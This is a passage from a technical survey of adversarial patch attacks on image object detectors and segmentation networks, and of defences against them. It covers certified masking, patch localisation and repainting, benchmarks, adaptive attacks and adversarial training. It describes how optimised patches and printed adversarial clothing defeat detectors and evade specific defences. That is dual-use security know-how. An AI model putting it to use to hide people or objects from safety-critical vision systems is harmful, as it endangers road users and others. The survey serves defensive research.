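The main certificate for segmentation comes from *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022). The method divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five copies, with each column visible in exactly one of them. One network fills in the missing parts of each copy, and an ordinary segmentation network then labels every pixel. Each pixel's final label is the most common one across the five copies. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If all five copies give a pixel the same label in the clean image, at least three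 will still give it that label after any attack.

On ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 150 classes, this method certified the correct label for 46.2% of pixels against a patch covering 0.5% of the image, but it lowered mean IoU on clean images from 53.1% to 24.9%. Large areas account for much of the 46.2%. With every class weighted equally, certified recall was only 13.0%, compared with 41.3% for classes that usually fill much of the picture, such as road and sky.

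Another version only detects attacks and leaves the original labels unchanged. It certified 63.6% of pixels against a patch covering 1% of the image, but raised false alarms on 20% of the correctly labelled pixels in clean images. Neither version gives a useful limit on how many pixels a patch can wrongly assign to a class, so both have the same problem as the detectors with patches that create objects that aren't there.

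Other researchers calculate the possible outputs of the detection network itself, but so far only for small networks or simpler tasks. *VerifIoU* (2024) calculates how far the IoU of a single box around a runway can fall when the image changes slightly. It leaves YOLO models and non-maximum suppression to future work. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a reduced YOLOv2 that takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Competing programs had to prove that the network still finds the object with at least one box after any change within a set limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) again used a reduced YOLOv2 with the same requirement.

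*From Decoupled to Coupled* (March 2026) comes closer to covering local changes. It verifies a network that locates specific points on an aeroplane while other objects appear in the picture. The share of verified images stayed fairly stable as more objects appeared in the background, but the network was more vulnerable when objects overlapped the aeroplane.

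## Locating a patch and removing it from the image

ObjectSeeker blanks out one side of the image after another because it does not locate the patch. Other defences search for the patch, erase it and pass the repaired image to an ordinary detector. They remove much less of the image and can protect an existing detector without retraining it. But they offer no proof of robustness, and they can erase a real object if they mistake it for a patch.

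### The common pipeline

Most of these programs work in four steps:

1. They score each region of the image for how much it resembles a patch.
2. They turn the scores into a mask M, a grid with 1 at every pixel to remove and 0 elsewhere.
3. They blank out the marked pixels, which gives the image x ⊙ (1 − M), or repaint them to match the surroundings.
4. They run the detector on the result.

Erasing the patch also helps a detector find objects the patch does not overlap, since a patch can suppress detections elsewhere in the image. The methods differ mainly in the cue they use to compute their scores.

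### Sharp gradients and high entropy

LGS (Local Gradients Smoothing), from 2019, detects abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In a strip of sky with brightness 100, 102, 101 and 103, the steps between neighbours are 2, 1 and 2. In a noisy patch with 10, 240, 15 and 250, they are 230, 225 and 235. LGS smooths the areas where large steps cluster. This works less well on most current patches, because they are optimised with a smoothness term that favours broad areas of colour. When Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested LGS for *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, they therefore erased the marked areas instead of smoothing them.

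Jedi, from 2023, measures entropy, which is high when a small window contains many different brightness values:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of pixels with brightness k. A plain grey window has an entropy of 0 bits, and a window with 16 equally common values has 4. Jedi keeps the areas whose entropy exceeds a threshold based on clean images. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, then completes the outline of the patch. As Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, point out, complicated backgrounds also have high entropy and can confuse such methods.

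### Learned segmentation

In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a network to mark patches pixel by pixel for their defence, SAC. They first trained it on 55,000 attacked images per data set, then computed new patches that it failed to mark and trained it on those as well.

A second step fills gaps in the network's mask. If the patch is a square of known size, the program removes every square of that size that differs from the mask by at most a set share of the square's area. Suppose the true patch has 10,000 pixels, and the network misses 1,500 of them and wrongly marks 500 others. The mask then differs from the patch by 2,000 pixels, or 20% of the patch's area, so with a limit of 25% the program removes the true square. The second step is guaranteed to remove the patch if the network's error is within the limit, but there is no proof that it will be.

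On COCO, a patch 100 pixels wide lowered a detector's mean AP from 49.0% to 14.4%, and SAC restored it to 45.0%. Against an attack that also targeted SAC, the first version of the network reached only 18.7%. Training on the harder patches raised this to 40.5%, and filling the gaps raised it to 44.0%.

The drawback is that the network learns from particular kinds of patches. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) found that its naturalistic patches defeated SAC, possibly because SAC had learned from patches that look like noise.

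### Mismatch with the surroundings

PAD, the method by Jing and colleagues, needs no training on patches. A patch comes from a different source than the rest of the picture, and PAD looks for two signs of this.

One sign is mutual information, which measures how much one window of the image reveals about the window next to it:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A) is the entropy of window A, and H(A|B) is the entropy that remains once B is known. If half the pixels in A are dark and half are bright, H(A) is 1 bit. If each pixel in A always matches the corresponding pixel in B, H(A|B) is 0 and I is 1 bit. If the two windows are unrelated, I is 0.

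The other sign is a difference in JPEG compression between the patch and the photograph. JPEG describes each block of pixels by numbers rounded to multiples of a step size. Suppose the photograph has a step of 10 and the patch a step of 4. Saving the whole picture again with a step of 10 leaves the photograph's numbers almost unchanged but turns a 36 in the patch into a 40. PAD saves the picture at several quality levels and compares how much each area changes.

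PAD adds the two maps together and keeps the areas with the highest values. To get clean outlines, it uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which divides a picture into regions but does not identify patches. If a large enough share of a SAM region lies in the high-value areas, PAD paints the whole region black.

Researchers disagree about whether mutual information is low or high in a patch. Jing and colleagues expect a patch to share little information with its surroundings, as do Wang and colleagues, whose program APEX uses the same measure. In *PatchBlock*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) measured unusually high values in patches. The formulas printed for PAD and APEX also give higher scores to windows with more mutual information, which contradicts the expectation of low values.

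Small windows may be the reason. Two unrelated windows of four pixels, each with four different brightness values, get 2 bits, the highest possible result, because every value in one window is paired with exactly one value in the other. Two plain grey windows get 0. The measure may therefore respond to busy texture, much as entropy does, and patterned clothes would probably cause false alarms.

PatchBlock uses this measure on small devices. It cuts the image into overlapping chunks about 50 pixels wide, picks out the most unusual ones and simplifies them, keeping 85% to 90% of their variation. It raised the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 from 3.0% to 68.7% under attack from a patch like the toaster sticker. It took 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop and 0.32 seconds on a small embedded computer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not report an adaptive attack, so these figures apply only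 to attackers who do not adapt to the defence.

### Failure to rebuild the image

NutNet (2024) splits the image into blocks and passes them through an autoencoder trained to rebuild only ordinary images. Where a rebuilt block differs too much from the original, NutNet paints the area grey. NutVLM (2026) adapts the method to driving images and can also cover the patch with a warning sign.

Adyolo adds "patch" to a YOLO detector's list of classes, and NAPGuard is a separate detector trained to find naturalistic patches. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the network. DIFFender uses an image generator with two text prompts, one to find the patch and one to repaint it.

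### APEX stage by stage

APEX, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, combines several of these cues in three stages.

APEX first crops the image around possible people, because a small patch's effect on image statistics is easy to miss in the full image. A patch 20 pixels wide covers only 0.2% of a 416 by 416 pixel image, but 4.4% of a 60 by 150 pixel crop around a person. To choose the crops, APEX runs the detector with a confidence threshold of 0.1, low enough that the detector usually still finds people under attack, and merges overlapping boxes. APEX would not examine a patch on a wall far from any person, because the patch would lie outside every crop.

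The second stage computes two maps for each crop. For the blur map, the program blurs the crop to weaken fine natural texture and calculates the mutual information E between neighbouring areas. The score is

E × (1 + 0.5 H̃)

where H̃ is the local entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The boundary map marks places where the direction or strength of edges changes suddenly, at three image sizes. APEX averages the two maps, keeps the top 15% of pixels and discards small isolated spots. It then removes every SAM region that lies more than 70% inside the marked area. Every crop has a top 15%, even one without a patch, so only the later filters stop the program from erasing part of a clean picture.

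In the third stage, the program enlarges the mask slightly and uses a network called LaMa to repaint the area from its surroundings.

The table shows the mean AP of YOLOv3 in Wang and colleagues' tests. AdvPatch is the patch made by Thys and colleagues, and T-SEA is a newer attack designed to transfer between detectors.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | Jedi | PAD | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 38.5% | 76.3% | 74.9% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
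| T-SEA | 24.3% | 71.4% | 47.5% | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 22.5% | 45.6% | 54.2% | 65.4% | 78.6% |
| LAP (naturalistic) | 15.7% | 47.8% | 51.2% | 60.2% | 76.8% |
| QR code (infrared images) | 18.4% | 47.9% | 38.9% | 49.0% | 61.5% |

APEX barely improves on PAD for the first two patches but does much better on the naturalistic ones. The boundary map mainly prevents false positives. Without it, APEX found 93.7% of the AdvPatch patches instead of 82.4%, but its false positive rate rose from 5.6% to 24.0%.

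APEX takes 6.9 to 9.2 seconds per image on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues reduced the average to 1.2 seconds by processing different images at the same time on eight cards, but each image still takes about as long as before. A car at 50 km/h travels about 97 metres in seven seconds, so the method is more suitable for checking recorded video than for use in a moving car.

### The 2025 benchmark

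Defences tend to do well in their own papers, where their creators choose the attacks and settings. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences under the same conditions, nine with no proof of robustness and two certified systems, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs from COCO and INRIA-Person, a set of pedestrian images, for a total of 94,000 attacked images. For hiding attacks, they put a patch on every labelled person. The attacker knew the detector but, in the main test, ignored the defence.

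The table gives the AP for people, averaged over the 11 detectors. The lowest AP is the worst result across all combinations of detector and hiding patch.

| Defence | Mean AP under attack | Lowest AP under attack | AP on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74% | not given | 92.70% |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% | 89.41% |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% | 91.41% |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% | 92.68% |
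| LGS | 71.58% | 29.55% | 86.64% |
| Adyolo | 63.12% | 26.59% | 92.69% |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% | 92.70% |
| Jedi | 58.85% | 18.96% | 87.86% |
| Zmask | 56.71% | 6.43% | 90.99% |
| DIFFender | 56.23% | 11.98% | 86.55% |

The best three are almost level on average and recover about three quarters of the AP lost to the patches. NutNet has the best worst-case result, but it lowered mean AP under attack on YOLOv7 from 65.1% to 63.7%. DIFFender's low score may be partly unfair, because its published code was incomplete and Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild the rest.

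PAD took about 30 seconds per image, while NutNet was among the fastest. Wang and colleagues measured 4 to 6 seconds for PAD, but even that is too slow for a moving car.

These defences can also stop appearing attacks, which the certificates for detectors do not cover. A patch designed to make YOLOv2 detect a person produced an AP of 35.4% for people who were not there. PAD and NutNet reduced the AP to zero on all six detectors tested. Adyolo made the result worse on five of the six because it still has a "person" class and sometimes classified the patch as a person.

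### Naturalistic patches and training data

Most of the defences did little against naturalistic patches. The next table shows the AP for people under four attacks, two of them naturalistic.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.9% | 52.4% | 74.4% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| T-SEA | 36.6% | 48.8% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
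| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 71.2% | 71.4% | 74.0% | 81.3% | 84.6% |

PAD added 34 to 37 points against the ordinary patches but only 10 to 13 against the naturalistic ones, which were weak to begin with. In the table, AP is higher under the naturalistic attacks than under the others, with or without a defence, except that NAPGuard did worst against DM-NAP. Defenders cannot rely on this weakness, because in the tests by Wang and colleagues, GNAP harmed undefended detectors at least as much as T-SEA did.

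Zheng and colleagues found that naturalistic patches differ from ordinary ones in their overall statistics. Ordinary patches resembled one another, while naturalistic ones were further from the rest, so a defence that had learned from ordinary patches often failed to recognise naturalistic ones. Earlier researchers had attributed these failures to fine detail, which they thought resembled the surroundings in a naturalistic patch but stood out in an ordinary one. When Zheng and colleagues measured the patches, they found little difference in fine detail between the two kinds.

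Retraining SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on 56,400 of the benchmark images raised AP by 15.09 points on average, which supports this explanation. Against AdvCloak, a clothing attack absent from the training images, SAC's AP rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, but Adyolo's rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%, so more varied data does not help every method equally. Retraining on a small or narrow dataset can even lower AP. After retraining on APRICOT, which contains 1,011 photographs of printed patches, NAPGuard's AP against AdvCloak fell from 52.2% to 43.9%.

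### Finding the patch does not guarantee protection

Some earlier papers judged a defence by how accurately it located patches. In the benchmark, NAPGuard was by far the most accurate, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which located patches with average accuracy.

A mask with a higher IoU can give less protection. Suppose a patch covers 1,000 pixels. A mask that covers the patch and 1,000 pixels around it has an IoU of only 0.5, but removes the attack completely. A mask that covers 700 of the patch's pixels and nothing else has an IoU of 0.7, but leaves 300 optimised pixels that may still fool the detector. The defences also located large patches more accurately than small ones, but protected people less well against the large ones.

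### Adaptive attacks

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on the defences. For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, they repeated those from the original papers. For Adyolo and NAPGuard, they added the defence's output to the loss to optimise for patches that the defence failed to mark. Against LGS, they made the patch smoother. Against PAD, they made the patch match its surroundings, because they could not calculate how changing the patch would affect SAM's regions.

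PAD kept most of its protection, while SAC was easy to bypass. DIFFender also held up better than NutNet, because the randomness of its image generator makes the patch harder to optimise. Patches with low entropy or weak activity inside the network are harder for Jedi and Zmask to find, but they are also weaker attacks, which helped both defences.

PAD may be easier to attack than its result suggests. The 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed that a defence can seem strong only because the attacker's usual gradient calculation fails. An attacker could do the calculation with a similar network that allows it in place of SAM, but the benchmark doesn't describe any such attack.

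Tests of SAC gave conflicting results. Liu and colleagues found that an adaptive attack lowered mean AP with SAC only from 45.0% to 44.0%. They computed a new patch for each image and placed it at random, while the benchmark used one pattern for many images and put it on people. The benchmark's patterns may have been less like the patches SAC was trained on. In Liu and colleagues' tests, mean AP with LGS fell from 35.2% to 15.9%, almost as low as the 14.4% without any defence.

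APEX kept most of its effect against three adaptive attacks by its own authors, which targeted the crops, the blur map and the boundary map. The attacks took 25 to 50 seconds per round for 500 rounds, or about three and a half to seven hours. An attacker who prints a patch once and uses it for months can easily spend that long, although Wang and colleagues count the extra computing time as an obstacle.

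### Printed patches

Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at three, six and nine metres, in five levels of light and from many angles. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch directly, and they did better in brighter light. LGS and NAPGuard removed printed patches well. PAD did worse than many of the others because it often misidentified people as patches and erased them.

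Wang and colleagues found the same weakness. Across five detectors and two distances, a printed patch succeeded in 19% to 30% of cases without a defence. The rate was 6.5% to 16.1% with PAD, 0.9% to 4.7% with Jedi and 1.0% to 3.7% with APEX. SAC made no difference. Jedi did better than PAD on printed patches, although PAD did much better on pasted ones.

One likely reason is that a printed patch passes through the same camera and compression as the rest of the scene, so the difference in JPEG quality that helps PAD find a pasted patch should largely disappear. Digital tests may therefore overstate how well PAD would work on a street.

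### Comparison with certified defences

To compare with DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, Zheng and colleagues limited the number and size of the patches, because both methods' proofs require this. The table shows the AP of YOLOv3 under the T-SEA attack.

| Defence | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| NutNet | 87.4% | 84.0% | 82.1% |
| PAD | 86.6% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
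| ObjectSeeker | 69.2% | 68.9% | not tested |
| DetectorGuard | 68.5% | 68.3% | not tested |
| SAC | 61.9% | 58.5% | 57.3% |

NutNet and PAD are clearly better against T-SEA, and they don't need to know how many patches there are. But T-SEA does not target any of the defences, and a better attack could lower the figures for NutNet and PAD by any amount. Objects with an ObjectSeeker certificate stay protected against every permitted patch, but only a minority of objects have one when the patch can be on the object itself.

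### Damage to clean parts of the image

The small losses on clean images in the benchmark understate the damage a defence can do, because AP for people does not change if the defence erases a shop window, a traffic light or even a face, as long as the detector still finds the person.

*False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this damage directly. It counts a patch as found if the mask covers at least half of it, and an image as damaged if the wrongly marked pixels exceed 10% of the correctly marked ones. The 10% threshold keeps small errors at the patch's edge from counting as damage. The table shows the results for a flower-shaped naturalistic patch.

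| Defence | Patches found | Images damaged | Share of marked pixels outside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| Jedi | 5.2% | 14.6% | 80.1% |
| PAD | 55.2% | 87.5% | 61.5% |
| NutNet | 85.4% | 99.7% | 63.6% |
| SATED | 84.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

SAC does little damage to the image because it marks almost nothing as a patch. PAD and NutNet find many more patches, but most of what they erase is not part of a patch.

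NutNet also protected detectors much less effectively here than in the benchmark. With the transformer detector DETR, NutNet lowered AP under attack for ten of the eleven patches. The two studies used different patches and settings, and neither study explains the gap. Jing is also the first author of the PAD paper, so an independent comparison would be useful.

SATED, the group's new method, uses a model that accepts both images and text. The prompt contains a description of patches and instructions to search the picture for suspicious areas, check whether each has a meaningful connection to its surroundings, and reconsider those that do. A newer version of SAM turns the model's boxes and points into a mask, and an image generator repaints the masked area. With Faster R-CNN, AP stayed above 90% for all eleven patches. Jing and colleagues report that an adaptive attack had almost no effect,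 but they give no figures for it and no running time.

They also found that careful repainting matters. For one patch, AP was 92.6% when they filled the mask with the image generator but 79.3% when they filled it with black. In the benchmark, however, the choice between black, grey and repainting made little difference overall. Repainting may help only when the mask is accurate, because otherwise errors in the mask do more harm than a crude fill.

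### What happens to occluders and unknown objects

Most of these cues measure how unusual an area looks, which is weak evidence that someone designed it to cause errors. They may flag a leaf on a stop sign because it has sharp edges and does not match the red paint around it. Removing the leaf does little harm, since it already hides what is behind it, but the mask may also remove part of the sign. Repainting cannot recover the hidden letters, because the program can only guess them from the surroundings.

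Unknown objects are a more serious problem. If a program erases a mattress and paints asphalt in its place, the detector receives a picture of an empty road. An anomaly score computed on the repaired picture would not reveal the mattress either. Filling the area with black is safer in this respect because it leaves a visible gap.

NutNet marks whatever a model of ordinary images cannot reconstruct, which is close to an anomaly score, so it could also mark a real but unknown object. SATED checks whether something fits the scene, and a mattress on a motorway could fail that check. In one published example, the model's stated reasons for removing several objects included that they did not fit the street. APEX is less prone to this error because it examines only the areas around the detector's candidate objects, but it could still erase an unfamiliar object that a person is carrying. None of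 these papers reports a test with unknown objects on the road.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, April 2026) comes closest to a test with natural disturbances, combining ten patches with three kinds of image noise. Its programs decide only whether an image contains a patch, without locating it. The best one was about 99% accurate on kinds of patches it had seen in training. On unfamiliar patches, the best combination was 79.9% accurate on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet, and noise lowered accuracy by another 5 to 6 points.

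Noise also made attacked detectors much less accurate. The mean AP of YOLOv8 was 36.7% on clean images, 33.4% with a patch and 15.9% with a patch and noise. Kumar and Agarwal did not test the detectors with noise alone, so most of the second drop could come from the noise. The noise also covers the whole image, so the study does not show how often a defence would mistake a single object, such as a leaf or a mattress, for a patch.

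The best available evidence on that question is indirect. APEX had a false positive rate of 27.5% on abstract paintings, whose shapes and colours resemble patches. Attacks with printed patches succeeded against APEX 6.3% of the time when the wearer's shirt was striped and 7.0% when it was checked, so ordinary patterns can also make a real patch harder to remove.

A safer design would run the detector on both the original picture and the one with areas erased. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a version of Jedi that does this and raises an alert if the two results differ. But, as with certified detection, there is no alert for a mattress that the detector does not detect in either picture. The program could instead report every area it erased, so that the car can treat each one as a possible obstacle. With PAD or NutNet, this might cause false warnings in most frames.

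## Training on occluded and attacked images

Developers can train the network itself to handle damaged images, whereas programs that erase patches leave the detector unchanged. They cover random parts of the training images to prepare the network for occlusion. For attacks, they compute a harmful patch for each image and train the network to give the right answer despite the patch.

### Covering part of each training image

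Occlusion augmentation hides part of a training image but keeps its label. If a rectangle covers a cat's head, the network has to learn to recognise the cat from its body. *Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2022) lists several versions, including Cutout, which blanks out random squares, and Random Erasing, which fills a random rectangle with random values.

*Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) reduced a network's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.17% to 4.31% by hiding a connected area of training images. Adding noise to about as many scattered pixels instead raised the error to 6.52%, so the improvement depended on the hidden area being connected. The network trained with random erasing also lost accuracy more slowly as the researchers hid more of each test image.

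Real occluders do not look much like the artificial blocks used in training, although the artificial blocks in a test may. *Occlusion-Aware Detection and Re-ID Calibrated Network for Multi-Object Tracking* (2023) pastes pieces of the background over objects, because noise and flat colours differ too much from trees or poles.

In *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate an object's orientation from one picture. Their 160,000 training videos contain little natural occlusion, so after an initial training phase they covered half of the training images with one or two patches, each hiding 5% to 30% of the picture. The table shows how often the estimate was within 30 degrees of the true orientation on photographs with realistic occluders added.

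| Model | Not hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | 79.8% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 63.0% |
| Orient Anything V1 | 71.0% | 66.9% | 61.3% | 48.0% |
| Orient Anything V2 | 76.5% | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.6% |

The new model performed well until 60% to 80% of the object was hidden. Orient Anything V2's performance dropped less at that level, but it uses larger images, and its training data overlap with the test set.

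A single black rectangle lowered accuracy more. Accuracy was 74.8% when the rectangle covered 40% of the object's box, 44.0% at 70% coverage and 20.4% at 80%. Two training patches could hide at most 60% of a picture, so the network had never been trained on such heavy occlusion.

Fischer and colleagues attribute the robustness at moderate levels partly to the training patches and partly to a later step that discards inconsistent points. They give no result for a model trained without the patches, so the size of the training effect is unknown.

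### Why training with masks raises certified accuracy

PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks, so training on masked images directly prepares the classifier to meet this condition. By default, training places two square masks, each 128 pixels wide, at random positions on each image.

In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) noticed that classifiers trained this way still failed on some masked images that showed plenty of the object. They therefore trained on the most harmful masks instead of random ones. With 36 masks, finding the worst pair means classifying 666 versions of every training image, which is too slow. Their shortcut finds the worst single mask and then the worst second mask to add to it, which takes 36 + 35 = 71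 classifications. A faster version starts with nine larger masks and then tries only the small masks that cover the worst large one, which takes 26 classifications in total.

Against a square patch covering 3% of the image, the faster version raised a vision transformer's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0%. For a 1% patch, certified accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. In a test of the convolutional network ResNet with nine masks, the shortcut reached 51.2%, compared with 51.6% for a full search and 45.1% for random masks from the same sets.

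The guarantee against patches still comes from PatchCleanser's masking procedure, so it disappears if someone uses the trained classifier alone.

### Training against the worst patch

Adversarial training puts the attack itself into the training. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, use a formula that, in the notation of the patch threat model, reads

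min_w E[ max_{P,z} L(f_w((1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z), y) + L(f_w(x), y) ]

f_w is the network with weights w, x is a training image and y is its correct label. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and E is the average over the training images. The inner step, max, searches for the patch position P and content z that cause the highest loss. The outer step, min, adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The second term keeps the network accurate on clean images.

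Suppose a classifier gives "stop" probabilities of 90%, 40% and 5% when three different patches are placed in turn on a stop sign. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the losses are 0.11, 0.92 and 3.00. The inner step picks the third patch because it has the highest loss, and the outer step changes the weights to raise the probability of "stop" with that patch in place. Another patch may then have the highest loss, so training repeats both steps many times.

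Because the inner step cannot try every patch, Rao and colleagues start with a random pattern and repeatedly nudge its pixels in the direction that raises the loss. In some versions, the program also moves the patch a few pixels if that makes it more harmful. They use patches 8 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 images and keep them away from the centre to avoid hiding the object.

An attack with 100 nudges caused errors on 99.8% of the images with an ordinary classifier, but on 18.1% with one trained against optimised patches at random positions. With 1,000 nudges, the trained classifier's error rate rose to 57.2%, so the shorter attack had made the protection look much stronger than it was. The training did not harm accuracy on clean images, where the error rate was 9.1%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary classifier.

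### PBCAT

Detectors make the inner step more expensive, because a street scene contains many objects and the earlier methods would have to search for a patch position on each. *PBCAT*, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, avoids this search and combines small patches with faint changes across the whole image. It prepares each training image as follows:

1. It gives each labelled object a 50% chance of receiving a square patch near the centre of its box. The square's side is 28% of the box's diagonal, or about 30 pixels for a pedestrian in a box of 40 by 100. The position varies because the detector could otherwise work out the box from the patch.
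2. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the 32 where changing the pixels would affect the loss most.
3. It changes the pixels in those squares by up to 64 brightness steps and adds a change of up to 4 steps to every pixel in the image.

The formula permits patch changes across the full brightness range, but the main experiments used this lower limit. The same calculation is used to update both the attack and the detector's weights, which reduces the computation needed. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training on faint changes alone.

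The next table shows Faster R-CNN's AP for people under adaptive attacks. AdvPatch is the patch by Thys and colleagues, AdvTexture covers clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT is an adversarial texture that looks like camouflage.

| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Jedi | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Training on faint changes only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
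| Training on square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Training on square patches and faint changes | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT beat training on faint changes by 29.7 points on AdvTexture, but nobody had designed that method for patches or clothes. Training on square patches alone gave no protection, even against a patch. In a version with 16 smaller squares, doubling the patch's width lowered AP against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%, possibly because a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from. Faint changes cover the whole object and leave it recognisable.

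The result depends heavily on the settings. AP against AdvTexture was 60.2% when the program kept half of the small squares, but only 19.0% when it kept 70%. The paper compares settings on the same attacks it uses for its main results, so AP may be lower against an unfamiliar texture.

On clean photographs of people, PBCAT lowered AP from 96.2% to 95.4%. Its protection varied between detectors, with AP against AdvTexture at 55.1% for FCOS but 16.8% for the transformer DN-DETR. Training on faint changes alone lowered FCOS's AP against AdvPatch from 53.9% to 29.9%. *PBCAT* leaves out YOLO detectors because the method starts from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet, and no such version of YOLO's network was available.

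### One set of clothes against nine defences

In October 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues from the same group at Tsinghua University tested printed clothes in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*. They began with FNC, a defence that caps unusually strong activity inside the network, and found that it no longer helped when they made an adaptive patch 1.5 times as wide. A huge board is hard to carry around, so they turned to clothes, which cover a similar area.

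They optimised a pattern on a 3D model of a person, shifting it slightly at each step so that it would still work despite tailoring errors. They optimised it against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: one without a defence, one with FNC and one trained on images with faint changes. They then had the pattern printed and sewn into a shirt and trousers.

Two actors turned in a circle in front of a camera. The attack succeeded in a frame if the detector returned no person box with a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5. The table shows the success rates for this set of clothes and for two others, each optimised against one version of the detector.

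| Defence | Clothes made against the undefended detector | Clothes made against the detector trained on faint changes | Clothes made against all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Training on faint changes | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| IDBD (entropy and sharp gradients) | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
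| FNC | 95.3% | 46.9% | 98.4% |

The combined set succeeded in at least 64.8% of frames against each of the nine defences, though it was optimised against only two of them. When the actor faced the camera, it succeeded in more than 80%. The defences generally did better when the actor stood sideways, probably because less of the pattern was visible.

The first two columns show that a weak test can be misleading. Training on faint changes looked almost perfect until it was tested against clothes made to defeat it. The experiment did not include PBCAT, so it does not show whether training on patches as well would have withstood those clothes. It also involved only two actors and, in the physical part, one type of detector.

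### Splitting the image into coarse and fine detail

In April 2026, the group published a defence called ASD, which Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combine with a detector trained on faint changes. ASD measures contrast at several scales. For a block of two by two pixels with values a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it calculates

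(b + d − a − c)/2, (c + d − a − b)/2 and (a + d − b − c)/2

These numbers measure the difference between left and right, between top and bottom, and between the diagonals. If the left half has brightness 0.2 and the right half 0.8, the three numbers are 0.6, 0 and 0. The program combines them into one strength, smooths it over neighbouring blocks and marks areas above a threshold of 0.17. It then repeats this on a coarser version of the image, with a higher threshold, to find larger shapes.

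The program blurs the marked areas at three different scales, runs the detector on the original image and the three blurred versions, and merges the boxes. An object that the blurring hides can therefore still appear in the result. A false object created by a patch can probably still appear too, but the detector tests covered only attacks that hide people.

An attacker can evade the threshold with a low-contrast pattern, so ASD also needs the trained detector. Zhang and colleagues prove that faint pixel changes produce only weak contrast. They then conclude the converse, that patterns with weak contrast must be faint changes, which is false. A plain black square on a white shirt drastically changes every pixel it covers but has no contrast inside it. The case for combining the threshold with the detector therefore rests on experiments.

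The evaluation used three adaptive attacks: one that followed the gradients through the whole defence, one that penalised contrast and one that kept the pattern's brightness within a narrow range. The Faster R-CNN results below are under adaptive attacks. AdvTshirt is a patch on a shirt, larger than AdvPatch.

| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on faint changes | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
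| NAPGuard with that training | 82.1% | 36.8% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
| ASD alone | 58.8% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| ASD with that training | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

The combination averages 68.7%, which is 21.7 points above NAPGuard, the next best. Neither part works well alone against clothes. On YOLOv8, the combination is less than five points ahead of LGS with the same training, and clean AP for people is only 64.7%.

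With Faster R-CNN, AP for people on clean images stayed at 96%, but mean AP over all COCO classes fell from 37.4% to 34.9%. Processing time rose from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image, still far less than APEX or PAD takes.

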